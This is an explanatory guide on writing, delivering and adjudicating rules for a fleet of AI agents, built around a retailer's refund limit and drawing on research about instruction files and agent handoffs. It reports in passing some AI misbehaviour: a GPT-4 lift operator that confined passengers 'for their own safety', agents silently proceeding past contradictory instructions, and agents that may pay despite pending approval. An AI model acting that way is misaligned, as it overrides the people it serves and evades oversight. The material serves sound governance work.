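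Without such an instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though to different degrees and not on every rule. He and colleagues then told all the judges to use the same strategy and measured disagreement, as entropy, on the five most disputed rules. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest on all five when the instruction was left out. Many of the strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

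The retailer could therefore start its rulebook with a line such as "If a rule's wording is unclear, choose the reading that serves its stated purpose." A narrow reading of the first version of Rule 4 would exclude the voucher, while a reading based on the rule's purpose would probably include it. The line is easy to test, but the retailer should check its effect on each rule.

Testing a rule on one model with varied instructions cannot replace testing it on several models. When He and colleagues had a single Qwen model apply the different strategies, the equality rule was the most stable of all 56 rules, with a maximum entropy of 0.029, but it was among the most disputed when five models judged it. A retailer that tested such a rule on only one vendor's model could conclude that the wording was settled and then find that the other vendor's agents read it differently.

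### Rewording until the readings converge

He and colleagues also tried to repair the rules themselves. They picked the five rules on which one model's readings varied most under the twelve strategies, and collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning that at least four of the twelve readings differed from the rest. They gave a small model three of these conversations, and it wrote ten new versions of the rule. The larger Qwen model then judged a set of difficult conversations under each version, using all twelve strategies, and the version with the lowest average entropy went into the next round. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if a round brought almost no improvement.

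In a second method, He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small model to write revisions. They rewarded agreement between the readings and penalised large changes to the text. Seven people then compared the old and new wordings. For each rule, the researchers chose the version with the lowest entropy among those that most of the seven thought had kept the meaning. They measured the results on the 5,000 conversations, which they had not used in the revisions.

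| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "must discourage and oppose" | "must not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and reputation | "must respect" | "must not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "must respect" | must not contain content that "violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
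| Threats to humanity | "must minimize" | "must prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | "must minimize" | "must prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements. The average would be 0.413 if one of twelve readings differed from the other eleven in every conversation, and 0.033 if that happened in only about one conversation in twelve.

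However, three of the five revisions turned a duty into a prohibition. A response with a spreadsheet formula neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it clearly complies with the new rule, which only prohibits promoting it. But an author who wanted the model to speak up against cruelty would have lost that requirement, even though most of the seven readers saw no substantial change. The twelve readings also all came from one model, and the equality rule shows how little one model's readings can reveal about other models.

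Low entropy shows only that the judges gave the same answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the retailer had defined a refund as "money returned to the customer's card". All five models would probably agree that the voucher did not count, so the entropy would be 0, but the agents could give away any amount in vouchers. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

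The remedy is to write down the intended answers before the test. Whoever is responsible for R4 at the retailer could collect 40 cases, most of them close to a boundary: a payout of exactly $200, two refunds on one order a week apart, a customer who says a manager has already approved the money. That person then records whether R4 requires approval in each case, and why. The test measures how often the models agree with each other and how often they match the recorded answer. If they agree on a wrong answer, the rule is clear but wrong. If they disagree with each other, the wording is unclear, or perhaps the retailer hasn't decided what it wants. Half of the cases should be set aside during redrafting, because wording revised to fit some cases can fail on others.

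Agents can also write the rules from recorded answers. In *MAC*, the task was to mark private information in documents. One agent applies the current rules to a batch of documents, and a program compares the results with human labels. A second agent studies the errors and decides whether to add, edit or remove a rule. A third agent writes new rules and a fourth edits old ones. A change is kept only if it improves the score on that batch. One learned rule for court documents is to mark specific dates of personal events, such as "22 August 2003", but not vaguer phrases such as "on a day in June".

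With its largest model, *MAC* scored an F1 of 67.3 out of 100 at marking private passages in legal documents. F1 combines the share of private passages the system found with the share of its marks that were correct. A rival method that improves whole prompts by evolutionary search scored 50.1. On medical records *MAC* scored only 26.7, and each test set had only 16 documents. In a separate experiment on the medical records, adding five similar labelled examples to the learned rules raised the score from 16.3 to 49.6, which suggests that worked examples can do what an abstract rule cannot. The retailer could use its reviewers' past decisions as labels, but it would have to trust them, because the system would turn a reviewer's habitual mistake into a rule. According to *MAC*, a new rule may also conflict with existing ones as the set grows.

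### Finding contradictions before release

Claude Code's system prompt contained such a conflict in early 2026. One part required the agent to use TodoWrite, a task-list tool, "ALWAYS", but the instructions for saving code changes were to "NEVER" use it. An agent saving a change had to break one of these instructions. No error message appeared, because a model just acts on one of them. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance, which warns that in such a case "Claude may pick one arbitrarily."

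In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) found the TodoWrite conflict with a method that a rulebook's author could copy. Mason divided the 1,490-line prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each with its subject and whether it required, forbade, advised or informed. Mason then ran five checks for problems such as a requirement and a prohibition on the same subject, or the same text in two places. Running every check on every pair of blocks would have taken 15,680 comparisons, but skipping pairs with nothing in common reduced this to between 100 and 200.

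The result was 21 "interference patterns". Four were direct contradictions over TodoWrite. Thirteen were overlaps, where two or three blocks stated the same constraint in slightly different words. The overlaps did no harm at the time, but they could conflict if someone edited one copy and forgot the others. The remaining four involved unclear priorities and hidden dependencies between blocks. Mason judges that a program could have detected 20 of the 21 by comparing labels, without a language model. The exception was a gap between two policies that applied in planning mode, where one restricted the tools for editing files and the other ruled out the usual workaround.

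Mason labelled the blocks by hand, and the same 21 patterns serve as both the result and the standard for judging it, so 20 out of 21 is not a measured detection rate. Nobody else has labelled the prompt independently, so how many conflicts the method missed is unknown. Mason studied only the text and did not test how often the contradictions changed what the agent did.

In a second phase, ten language models read the same prompt one after another and noted anything interesting, each seeing the notes of the models before it. Together with shorter runs on the prompts of OpenAI's and Google's coding agents, this produced 152 findings for $0.27. Some were conflicts that comparing single words would miss. For example, Google's prompt required a sentence of explanation before every tool call but also limited output to fewer than three lines, which is impossible in a task with several calls.

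In October 2026, after an outside review, Mason corrected three statements about this phase:

- The rule of stopping only after three models in a row saw no need to continue had applied in full only to Claude Code. The other two runs stopped at the first such vote.
- Nobody had recorded whether each finding was right, and the models could not have confirmed each other's findings because they had instructions not to repeat them.
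- The claim that different models find different kinds of problem became a hypothesis, since the same instruction would produce that pattern even with a single model.

The 152 findings are therefore leads of unknown quality. The corrections do not affect the 21 patterns.

Dos Santos and colleagues checked a larger sample, using a small Gemini model to look for contradictions in 100 instruction files from popular software projects. The model flagged 28 files, and one of the researchers read the flagged passages and confirmed conflicts in 16 of them (57%). One of these files told agents to put new components in one directory and, a few lines later, to create them in another. Nobody searched the other 72 files by hand, so the model may have missed some conflicts. Of the 16 files with confirmed conflicts, 81% had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all the files. Long files offer more chances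 for contradictions, though length may not cause them by itself.

Dos Santos and colleagues describe six "configuration smells", or common faults in such files, and conflict is one of them. Another that matters for drafting is the blind reference, which points an agent to a document without explaining what is in it or when to read it. They confirmed 14 blind references. "See the returns policy" would be a blind reference, and a drafter could fix it by writing "For goods bought abroad, see the returns policy for the customs form".

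Mason argues that an agent cannot detect contradictions in instructions it has to act on, because the judgement that lets it carry on also hides them. That is plausible for an agent busy with a refund, but Claude Opus 4.6, the first of the ten readers, did well at finding contradictions in Claude Code's prompt. The task seems to matter more than the model, so the retailer can have its existing models look for conflicts in a separate session.

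A rulebook written in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar already has most of the labels that a checking program needs, and *IG Parser* (2025) presents software for encoding such statements. Thirty rules form 435 pairs. The checking program can pick out the pairs that concern the same agents and the same action, and a model can then read the whole rulebook for less obvious conflicts. If R11 required refund agents to repay the full price of a recalled product at once, it would conflict with R4 whenever the product cost more than $200. A person would have to decide which rule should give way and write the exception into it, since neither the program nor the model can determine what the retailer prefers.

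### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, which fix the answer in advance, and standards, which leave a judgement to whoever applies them. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. R4 is now a rule in this sense, but the fraud norm is a standard because the word "suspects" calls for judgement.

He and colleagues summarise the legal arguments for and against broad standards. A broad standard can adapt to circumstances its drafters did not foresee, and it is easier to pass because legislators who disagree can each vote for the meaning they prefer. It is also harder to interpret and enforce. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour, as the Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies. The most useful point for a fleet is that the value of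 a standard depends on the institutions around it. Courts can work with a word like "reasonable" because judges follow earlier rulings and higher courts correct lower ones, but agents that have only a text file have neither precedent nor appeals.

He and colleagues give an example of a standard without such institutions. They told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. Passengers mentioned a deadly virus and a strict lockdown, and then a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept the couple inside for their own safety. This was a single conversation with an old model, but the failure fits the tendency towards broad readings in the later experiments.

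Precision also seems to help models agree. When a single model applied the twelve strategies, the least stable rules included those on minimising existential and long-term risks, and the most stable included bans on medical advice and on threats, though a broad rule about being ethical was also among the most stable. Precise rules cause different problems. Under R4, an agent can refund one customer $199 on each of three orders without approval, but needs approval for a $201 refund that is obviously due.

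The choice between a precise rule and a general standard should depend heavily on how often the question comes up. If a fleet handles 1,000 refunds a day, an afternoon spent defining "compensation" is soon worth the time. Customers' threats to harm an employee are rare and can take many forms, so a standard such as "Get a person at once if anyone may be in danger" will cover more of them than a list would.

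Fraud lies between these cases. It is common enough to deserve care, but too varied for a complete definition. A workable draft keeps the standard and marks its edges with examples, as the learned rule about dates did:

*R9. A refund agent must pass a case to a reviewer, without accusing the customer, when it has a specific reason to doubt the customer's account. A customer who changes the story of what arrived has given such a reason. A customer who has only lost the receipt has not.*

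The two examples resolve the disagreement between the model that handed over everyone without a receipt and the model that waited for proof. The models will still disagree on some cases that fall between the examples, such as a customer with three damaged parcels in a month. The retailer can add an example when its tests find such a case, and an adjudicator can rule on those that first appear in live work.

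## Delivering the rules and setting which text prevails

R4 and R9 still have to reach 60 agents, most of which will also receive other instructions, such as a department's own file, a developer's preferences, or a message from the agent that assigned the task. The retailer has to know which texts each agent gets and decide which one prevails when two conflict.

### What Claude Code loads

Suppose that some of the 15 coding agents run in Claude Code and the rest in OpenAI's Codex. When a Claude Code session starts, the program looks for four kinds of instruction file. Anthropic lists them in load order, from the broadest scope to the narrowest:

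1. The managed file, which an administrator installs for everyone who uses a machine.
2. The user file, which holds one person's preferences for all projects.
3. The project file, which a team shares along with its code.
4. The local file, CLAUDE.local.md, which holds one person's notes on one project.

If the session starts in a subdirectory, Claude Code also loads the project and local files of every directory above it, from the top down. An agent that starts in the payments folder gets the file for the whole repository first, then the payments team's file. The program joins all these files, and no file replaces another. If the first file bans a software library and the second recommends it, both statements are in the context window, and Anthropic warns that Claude "may pick one arbitrarily".

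Some instructions load later. A file in a folder below the starting point loads only when the agent reads or edits something in that folder. A path-scoped rule has a header that lists file patterns, such as everything under the payments folder, and loads when the agent opens a matching file. Loading on demand saves room in the context window, but an agent that plans a change to the payments code before opening any of it will plan without the rule. If a typing error prevents Claude Code from parsing the header, it ignores the header and loads the rule in every session. Files that load on demand have a size limit, which is 40,000 characters for a model with a 200,000-token window. If a file is longer, the agent receives only the start and a note to read the rest.

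The joined text arrives as a user message, so it ranks below the system prompt. Anthropic offers a launch option, `--append-system-prompt`, for instructions that need to be in the system prompt. Someone has to supply it at every launch, so Anthropic recommends it more for scripts and automation than for interactive work. It would suit a fleet that a script starts.

### What Codex loads

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* sets out the order in which Codex reads AGENTS.md files. Codex first reads one file from its own home directory. It then goes from the top of the project down to the working directory, reading at most one file from each directory. If a directory contains AGENTS.override.md, Codex reads that file instead of the AGENTS.md beside it.

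Files from different directories all stay in the prompt, as they do in Claude Code. But OpenAI says files closer to the working directory "override earlier guidance because they appear later".

By default, Codex stops adding project files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words. It starts at the top of the directory tree, so it leaves out the deepest files. The payments team's file, which is supposed to override the others, would be left out first. The software vendor Unblocked points out that nothing in the session shows that files have been omitted.

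### What a subagent receives

According to Anthropic, a subagent in Claude Code has its own context window. It gets a task message from the agent that delegated the work and loads the same CLAUDE.md files as the main session. It does not get the conversation so far unless it is a "fork", a copy that starts with the parent's whole history.

Two built-in subagents, however, start without any of these files so that they run faster and cost less: Explore, which searches code, and Plan, which helps plan changes. A developer can also make a custom subagent skip the user, project and local files. The managed file still loads unless the subagent's definition comes from the administrator's managed settings. Anthropic justifies leaving the files out on the grounds that the main agent still has the rules when it reads the subagent's report. If the subagent needs a rule, such as one to ignore a certain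 folder, Anthropic advises the user to restate it when asking Claude to delegate.

Claude Code also has an experimental feature that lets a lead agent start a team of agents that work in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate is a full session that loads CLAUDE.md and receives a starting prompt from the lead. The lead's conversation does not carry over, so if a manager told the lead in chat to leave the payments code alone this week, the teammates will not know unless the lead passes it on.

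According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, every custom Codex subagent has its own developer instructions and inherits settings such as the model from its parent if its definition omits them. The page does not mention AGENTS.md, so the retailer should test whether a Codex subagent can quote R4 before relying on it.

The 40 refund agents are not coding agents, so the retailer would probably build them with a general framework such as LangGraph. In LangGraph, a developer writes a program as a graph of steps that share state, and the developer's code determines what goes into each model's prompt. A subagent gets the rulebook only if that code includes it. The safest design is to have one function build every agent's prompt and always include the rulebook, so that nobody can forget it when adding a new subagent.

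### What delegation loses

A subagent that has the rulebook can still break a rule if it lacks the fact that makes the rule apply. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) measured how often such facts disappear. Their agents checked the identities of a bank's customers under ten written rules. One task required an agent to freeze an account and alert a person when a customer's name was close to one on a sanctions list. The researchers gave the same tasks to a single agent, a pipeline of three agents, and an orchestrator with subagents. Every agent had the full text of the rules but saw a tool's result only if it had called the tool itself.

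On the tasks where a fact had to cross two handoffs in the divided designs, the results were as follows.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | lost 0 of 16 facts | lost 9 of 16 (56%) | lost 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | lost 0 of 27 | lost 1 of 30 (3%) | lost 1 of 18 (6%) |

The losses caused both missed checks and false alarms. When a handoff left out a company's hidden owner, nobody screened that owner. When a handoff left out a mismatch in birth date and nationality that cleared a customer, the deciding agent raised a needless alarm.

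These counts are small, and the agents did poorly overall, meeting all the criteria for success in only 8 of 596 episodes. Li and Wang counted a fact as lost when certain strings, such as "dob_mismatch", appeared in none of the handoffs, so some of the facts counted as lost may have been paraphrased. The gap between the two models suggests that newer ones would lose fewer facts, but Li and Wang did not test frontier models.

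A requirement can also survive a handoff but lose its force. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which one agent had correctly found a blocker, a condition that had to be met before anyone acted, and varied how it was passed to the next agent. When they passed on the blocker's state directly, the blocker stayed binding every time. When the handoff compressed it or made it part of a plan, it repeatedly became a caveat that the next agent could mention and set aside. At the retailer, "do not pay until a reviewer approves" might become "reviewer approval is still pending", and the next agent might pay.

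One remedy is to have the orchestrator copy the requirements word for word. In *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator listed each of a user's requirements as an exact quotation with a condition that a program could check. The program discarded any item whose quotation did not appear in the request, then signed the list so that no later agent could alter it unnoticed. The small model Qwen3-8B still made some decisions that broke a requirement. Those violations disappeared when the researchers supplied a correct list, so the errors came from the step in which the model wrote the list. With two other models and no attacker, the signed lists led to more violations than ordinary structured handoffs (11.1% against 2.8% for one model, and 16.7% against 8.3% for the other), though the researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

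A fleet's standing rules do not need this step. The retailer knows them before any customer writes in, so a program can put the original text of R4 in every agent's prompt. The handoff then only has to include the details of the case, such as the amounts already paid. Chen and colleagues mention related evidence from another 2026 study, MasDrift, which found fewer unauthorised actions when every call to a model included the user's original request.

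Some rules remain out of a subagent's reach even then. Suppose an orchestrator asks one subagent to refund $150 to a customer's card and another to send the same customer an $80 voucher. Both subagents have R4 in their context, and both amounts are under $200, but neither subagent can see the total. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance into agent systems, calls this decidability loss. It offers a formula for where to check such a rule. If the rule comes from layer i of a chain of agents and the action happens at layer j, the check belongs at layer

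j′ = max { k : i ≤ k ≤ j, and an agent at layer k has the information to decide }.

j′ is the layer closest to the action that has the necessary facts. Here the orchestrator is layer 0 and the subagents are layer 1. Only the orchestrator has both amounts, so j′ = 0 and it must apply R4 before it delegates.

### Load order and precedence

The program that assembles a prompt can guarantee load order, the order in which files appear in the text, but it can't guarantee precedence in the legal sense, which is a rule about which text prevails. Once two files are joined, only the model can settle a conflict between them, based on either a habit learned in training or an instruction about which file prevails.

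Coding tools differ in how the order of instructions affects which ones prevail. Cursor, an AI code editor, applies team rules first, then project rules, then user rules, and gives precedence to the earlier source, according to documentation quoted by Unblocked. Codex gives precedence to the later source. OpenCode, another coding agent, combines its instruction sources in a fixed order, with a warning to developers that "ordering is not an override mechanism". The editor Zed avoids conflicts between instruction files by loading only the first one it finds from a list of nine names, according to Augment Code.

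| Tool | What it does with several instruction files | Which one prevails, according to its documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Joins them, broadest scope first | Neither; Claude may follow either |
| Codex | Joins them, top directory first | The later one |
| Cursor | Merges them, team rules first | The earlier one |
| OpenCode | Combines them in a fixed order | Order does not decide |
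| Zed | Loads one and ignores the rest | The question does not arise |

In September 2026, Anthropic stated in its documentation that Claude Code loads a user's personal rules before the project's rules, "giving project rules higher priority". By late November the load order was the same, but Anthropic had removed the claim about priority. It now writes "Neither set overrides the other" and advises users to keep the two consistent.

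Codex can give the model a written rule for which instructions prevail. The rule appears in *Add hierarchical agent prompt (#8996)*, a change in a public copy of the Codex source code. If two AGENTS.md files conflict, the one deeper in the folder tree overrides the higher one, and direct instructions from the system, developer or user override both. According to the accompanying *AGENTS.md* page, Codex adds this guidance only when a particular setting is on. Letting the deeper file prevail makes sense for code, where the payments team, for example, probably knows best how to test its own folder. It would be a bad rule for refunds, because any department could override the company's limit by writing its own file.

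### Three rules from law, and a clause for the rulebook

Lawyers have three traditional rules for conflicts between texts:

- The higher text prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), so a statute defeats a town's bylaw.
- The specific text prevails over the general (*lex specialis*), so a law on selling medicines defeats a law on selling goods.
- The later text prevails over the earlier (*lex posterior*), so a new statute defeats an old one that is inconsistent with it.

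Giving priority to the higher text can conflict with giving priority to the more specific one. Suppose the retailer's furniture department has its own file with rule F2, which says "A refund agent may refund up to $350 for furniture damaged in delivery without approval." A customer reports that a $300 table has arrived with a broken leg. The agent needs a reviewer's approval if the higher text prevails, because R4 is in the company rulebook, but can pay at once if the more specific text prevails, because F2 covers furniture damaged in delivery.

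Legal systems usually put rank first, since otherwise a town could escape any statute by writing a more detailed bylaw. By custom, a later general law does not normally displace an earlier specific one, unless the lawmakers meant it to. Suppose R12, an old rule in the company rulebook, lets agents refund recalled heaters up to $300 without approval, and the retailer then lowers the limit in R4 to $100. Under this custom, the exception for heaters survives, which could surprise the retailer. A manager who wants the new limit to cover heaters has to repeal R12 by name.

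A precedence clause for the retailer could read:

*R1. If an agent cannot comply with two rules at once:*

*(a) A rule in the company rulebook prevails over a rule in a department's file. Both prevail over a message from another agent.*

*(b) Within one file, the rule for the narrower set of cases prevails, even if it is older.*

*(c) If neither rule is narrower, the one with the later date prevails.*

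*(d) The order in which the rules appear makes no difference.*

*(e) If the agent still cannot tell which rule prevails, it must ask a reviewer before acting and give both rule numbers.*

For the broken table, R4 prevails under part (a), so the agent asks for approval. For a $250 heater, R12 prevails under part (b). A department can still be stricter than the company. If F2 required approval for anything over $100, an agent could comply with both rules by asking, so there would be no conflict for R1 to resolve. If the company wants the furniture department to have its $350 limit, it should write that exception into R4. It would also have to change the payment system, which will otherwise reject the payment whatever the agents conclude from R1.

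Part (e) suits refunds because a customer can usually wait an hour. But when a coding agent is halfway through moving a database, stopping may do more harm than following either rule, so the retailer may want a different fallback.

R1 works only if the model receives the level and date of every rule. Claude Code strips HTML block comments (notes for human maintainers) and the headers of path-scoped rules before the text reaches the model, so a level or date written there is lost. Both therefore belong in the text of the rule itself, as in "R4 (company, 3 March 2026)".

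R1 also cannot make the rulebook override the system prompt. Claude Code, for instance, adds its own instructions about how to save code changes. If the retailer's rules differ, Anthropic advises turning off the built-in instructions with a setting, which is more reliable than adding a sentence that contradicts them.

Since R1 is only text, the retailer should test it on cases where two rules conflict, running each case twice with the files in opposite orders. If an agent asks for approval when the company rulebook comes last but pays at once when the furniture file comes last, the model is following the order of the files instead of R1.

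### One text for two vendors

The coding agents all work in the same repositories, so the simplest arrangement is to put a single AGENTS.md at the top of each one. Codex reads it by default. Claude Code can read it from version 2.1.277, but by default does so only if there is no project or local CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md therefore stops Claude from reading the shared rules in that copy of the project. To avoid this, Anthropic says the retailer can either change a setting so that Claude reads both files or add a CLAUDE.md with the single line `@AGENTS.md`, which imports the shared file. The import also works in older versions and never causes Claude to read the text twice.

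A fleet that runs both Codex and Claude Code should avoid AGENTS.override.md. Codex reads that file in place of AGENTS.md and Claude Code never reads it, so a temporary exception written there would reach only the Codex agents. Imports inside AGENTS.md are also risky. Claude Code replaces `@returns-policy.md` with the contents of that file, but OpenAI describes no such feature for Codex, so Codex agents may see only the file name. The shared text should also stay well under Codex's 32 KiB limit, though Claude Code accepts files of up to 4 MiB at launch.

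The retailer can keep one master copy of the rules that apply in every repository. Its device-management software can write that copy to Claude Code's managed file and to the AGENTS.md in Codex's home directory. The Codex file is easier to bypass, because changing one setting makes Codex use a different home directory. OpenCode's configuration also accepts a web address as a source of instructions, so many machines could use one copy.

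For the refund agents, the retailer's program can read the master copy and put it in the developer message for OpenAI's models and in the system prompt for Claude. In Claude Code, the same words arrive as a user message and have less authority, so even if R4 passes a test in a refund agent, a coding agent might not treat a rule the same way.

### Checking what each agent loaded

In Claude Code, the command `/context all` lists the instruction files that loaded at launch. It leaves out files from subdirectories that load later, so a fleet needs a fuller record. The InstructionsLoaded hook can provide one by logging which instruction files load, when and why. Codex keeps session logs that an administrator can check for the same purpose. OpenAI also suggests asking Codex to list its instruction sources. This is quicker than checking the logs, which the program writes, but the model can be wrong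 about its own context.

Both tools have size limits, so a log can list a file's name even when only part of the file arrived. To check, the retailer can end the rulebook with a line such as "End of rulebook, version 12, 31 rules" and ask a test agent in each setup to quote it. For the refund agents, the program that builds the prompt can record a hash of the rulebook, a short code that changes if any character in the text changes. If one of the 40 hashes differs from the rest, that agent has a different rulebook.

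Subagents need a separate test, because a Claude Code session that quotes the last line correctly may hand its next search to an Explore subagent, which starts without the rulebook.

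## Settling disagreements between agents over what a rule means

An agent can use R1 to decide which of two texts prevails, but R1 doesn't help when two agents read the same text differently. The voucher dispute was an interpretive conflict of this kind. Under the first wording of Rule 4, the refund agent counted only the $150 refund. Suppose one of the five reviewing agents adds the $80 voucher and gets $230. Both agents have followed the rule as they read it, so the retailer needs one reading that all 60 agents will apply from then on.

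The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why a society needs a way to get such an answer. *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), separates primary rules, which impose duties, from secondary rules, which give people the power to introduce, change or apply the primary ones. Rule 4 is a primary rule. *The Meaning of Law in The Concept of Law* lists the defects that secondary rules remedy as "uncertainty, staticity and inefficiency". Inefficiency here means that arguments over whether someone broke a rule can go on indefinitely because nobody has the power to end them. Hart's remedy was a rule of adjudication, which gives someone that power and sets the procedure.

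*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) shows that a single public reading of a rule is useful even if the institution that supplies it cannot punish anyone. In the paper's model, a seller deals separately with two buyers and can cut costs in ways that a buyer may consider a breach. Only a boycott by both buyers deters the seller, and each buyer loses something by boycotting. Each buyer also judges what counts as a breach in a way the other cannot inspect. If an institution publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not, both buyers know when to boycott. Hadfield and Weingast prove that an equilibrium exists in which this deters the seller, provided that the classifications are general, stable and impersonal, and that buyers can have their unusual circumstances considered.

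Refund agents face a coordination problem similar to the buyers', although they are not protecting their own profits and the proof does not show how such institutions arise. A reviewer who stops one voucher achieves little if the customer can start a new chat and reach an agent that reads the rule the other way.

A dispute procedure for the fleet could have six steps.

| Step | What happens | What supports it |
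|---|---|---|
| Notice | An agent or a program reports that two readings of a rule lead to different actions | Experiments with contradictory instructions, and with files that contradict code |
| Hold | Software stops the disputed action, and a default applies in the meantime | A proposal for agents that run buildings |
| Refer | The adjudicator gets the facts and both readings | Proposals, and the practice of human communities |
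| Decide | The adjudicator chooses a reading and gives reasons | Experiments with model judges, votes and debates, mostly on general questions |
| Publish | The ruling goes into a log that every agent consults | The practice of courts |
| Amend | If the question keeps coming back, the adjudicator proposes new wording | Experiments in which models redraft rules |

### Noticing the disagreement

When agents interpret a rule differently, there is no error message. The refund agent has one rule and reads it one way, and nothing in its context shows that a reviewer would read it differently. If Mason is right, no agent can detect a conflict that it also has to resolve.

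*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports a weaker claim. The researchers wrote 100 detailed requests, for example for an email of exactly five sentences, and added demands that contradicted them, such as a minimum of ten sentences. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for contradictions, it spotted them well, with an average F1 score of 87.3%. When they asked it to carry out the requests, it mentioned the contradiction in only 45% of cases. GPT-4o went ahead without comment in 97.5% of cases with one or two contradictions.

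A later experiment contradicts Mason's argument as a general claim. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave coding agents projects whose instruction file contradicted the existing code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, so it nearly always detected the conflict it resolved. Codex did so in only 2 of 80. But when the researchers added a sentence that gave the code precedence and asked the agents to report any inconsistencies, both agents reported conflicts in every run. An instruction seems to be enough to make a silent agent report a conflict, at least when the contradiction is in plain view.

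The retailer should not rely on this too much. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply, after writing the code, and a report at that stage would come too late to stop a payment. The coding agents also had two sources to compare, whereas a refund agent that takes "refund" to mean money on a card has only Rule 4, which looks clear to it.

The rulebook can at least ask for a report before the agent acts:

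*R2. If an agent can read a rule in two ways that lead to different actions, or if another agent objects to its reading, it must not take the disputed action. It must send the adjudicator the rule number, the facts and both readings.*

Someone has to compare decisions to find the conflicts that no single agent can see. The retailer could take 20 of each day's 1,000 refunds, give the same facts to an agent from each vendor in separate sessions, and look for cases where the answers differ. A program can also catch likely disputes before payment by flagging any order where the refund is under $200 but the refund and vouchers together are over $200. This check would have caught the $230 case, and it can be used without first deciding whether vouchers count.

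### Holding the payment and referring the question

When the reviewing agent objects, the payment system marks the voucher as held. Software should enforce the hold, since an agent under pressure from a customer might pay anyway. The hold should also cover as little as possible. Both readings of the rule allow a $150 refund without approval, so the customer gets the refund immediately and waits only for the voucher.

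A hold needs a default action because events continue while the adjudicator decides. In the office block that Ghoroghi describes, a refused command leaves the building on its standing schedule, which the verifier keeps certified as safe. The grid's offer in that example lapses after 60 seconds, and the first proposal, the refusal and a revised proposal all happen within 47 seconds. The retailer has more time to settle a disagreement about a voucher. But if two agents disagree about whether a rule requires them to warn a customer about a recalled heater, waiting is dangerous, so the default should be to give the warning.

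The referral has to include every fact that either reading depends on, since facts can get lost when one agent hands work to another. For the voucher, it should contain the two amounts, the order number, the version of Rule 4 and each agent's reading in its own words. A program can copy the amounts from the payment records so no agent has to summarise them.

Disputes should go first to whoever can settle them with little effort. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of communities that share fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, found that those that lasted tended to give their members quick access to low-cost, local ways of resolving conflicts. Ghoroghi notes that Pitt and colleagues later implemented Ostrom's design principles in electronic institutions.

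*Governance Constitution Templates* (Schneider, 2026) offers eight dispute processes for human communities that use a governance bot. They range from direct talks between the two parties to a randomly selected jury, and a community can arrange them as steps from simple to complex. The retailer could start with a search of past rulings, then refer the dispute to an interpreter agent and finally to a person. Direct talks are a poor first step for language models. The two agents may well agree, but their agreement would not bind anyone else, and experiments on debate suggest that it would be weak evidence that their answer is right.

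### Who could decide

| Adjudicator | Cost of a dispute | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent for itself | Nothing extra | Customers in the same position get different treatment |
| The orchestrating agent | One more model call | It has to judge a plan it made itself, or another orchestrator rules differently |
| A vote among models | One call for each voter | The voters make the same mistake |
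| A separate interpreter agent | One call, plus the work of testing it | One misreading binds the whole fleet |
| A program | A programmer's time at the start, then almost nothing | Nobody has defined the terms it needs |
| A person | Minutes of paid work and perhaps hours of waiting | There are too many disputes to read properly |

When the rulebook has no dispute procedure, each agent decides for itself what a rule means. This is tolerable when the difference doesn't matter, such as whether "reply briefly" means two sentences or four. It is unsuitable for Rule 4, because customers would learn to try again in the hope of reaching an agent that reads the rule in their favor.

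An orchestrator is a convenient judge because it often has all the facts, but it may already have told one subagent to refund $150 and another to send the voucher. Models tend to favour text that they identify as their own. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three small models two conflicting answers to a question and switched the labels showing which answer was the model's own, without changing the wording. Being labelled as the model's own multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 2.1 to 3.7, while moving the answer elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference. An orchestrator that has already acted on one reading of Rule 4 is therefore a doubtful judge of that reading.

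A separate interpreter agent has no earlier answer to defend, and it keeps the fleet consistent by applying one reading to every agent. The retailer can test the interpreter on the 40 cases with recorded answers that it used when drafting R4. But a specialised model may not read rules more reliably. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with models built to make decisions, having both score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev, even when their instructions warned them about Jev's known weaknesses.

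A program can settle some disputes exactly. In 2009, Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman worked out how software can find and resolve conflicts between norms written in a formal language. Each norm covers certain agents and actions and can have constraints, such as a range of amounts. An obligation and a prohibition conflict if they can apply to the same agent and the same action while all their constraints hold. Take R4 and the imagined R11 on recalled products:

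- R4 forbids a refund agent to pay x without approval when x > 200.
- R11 obliges a refund agent to pay x at once when x is the price of a recalled product.

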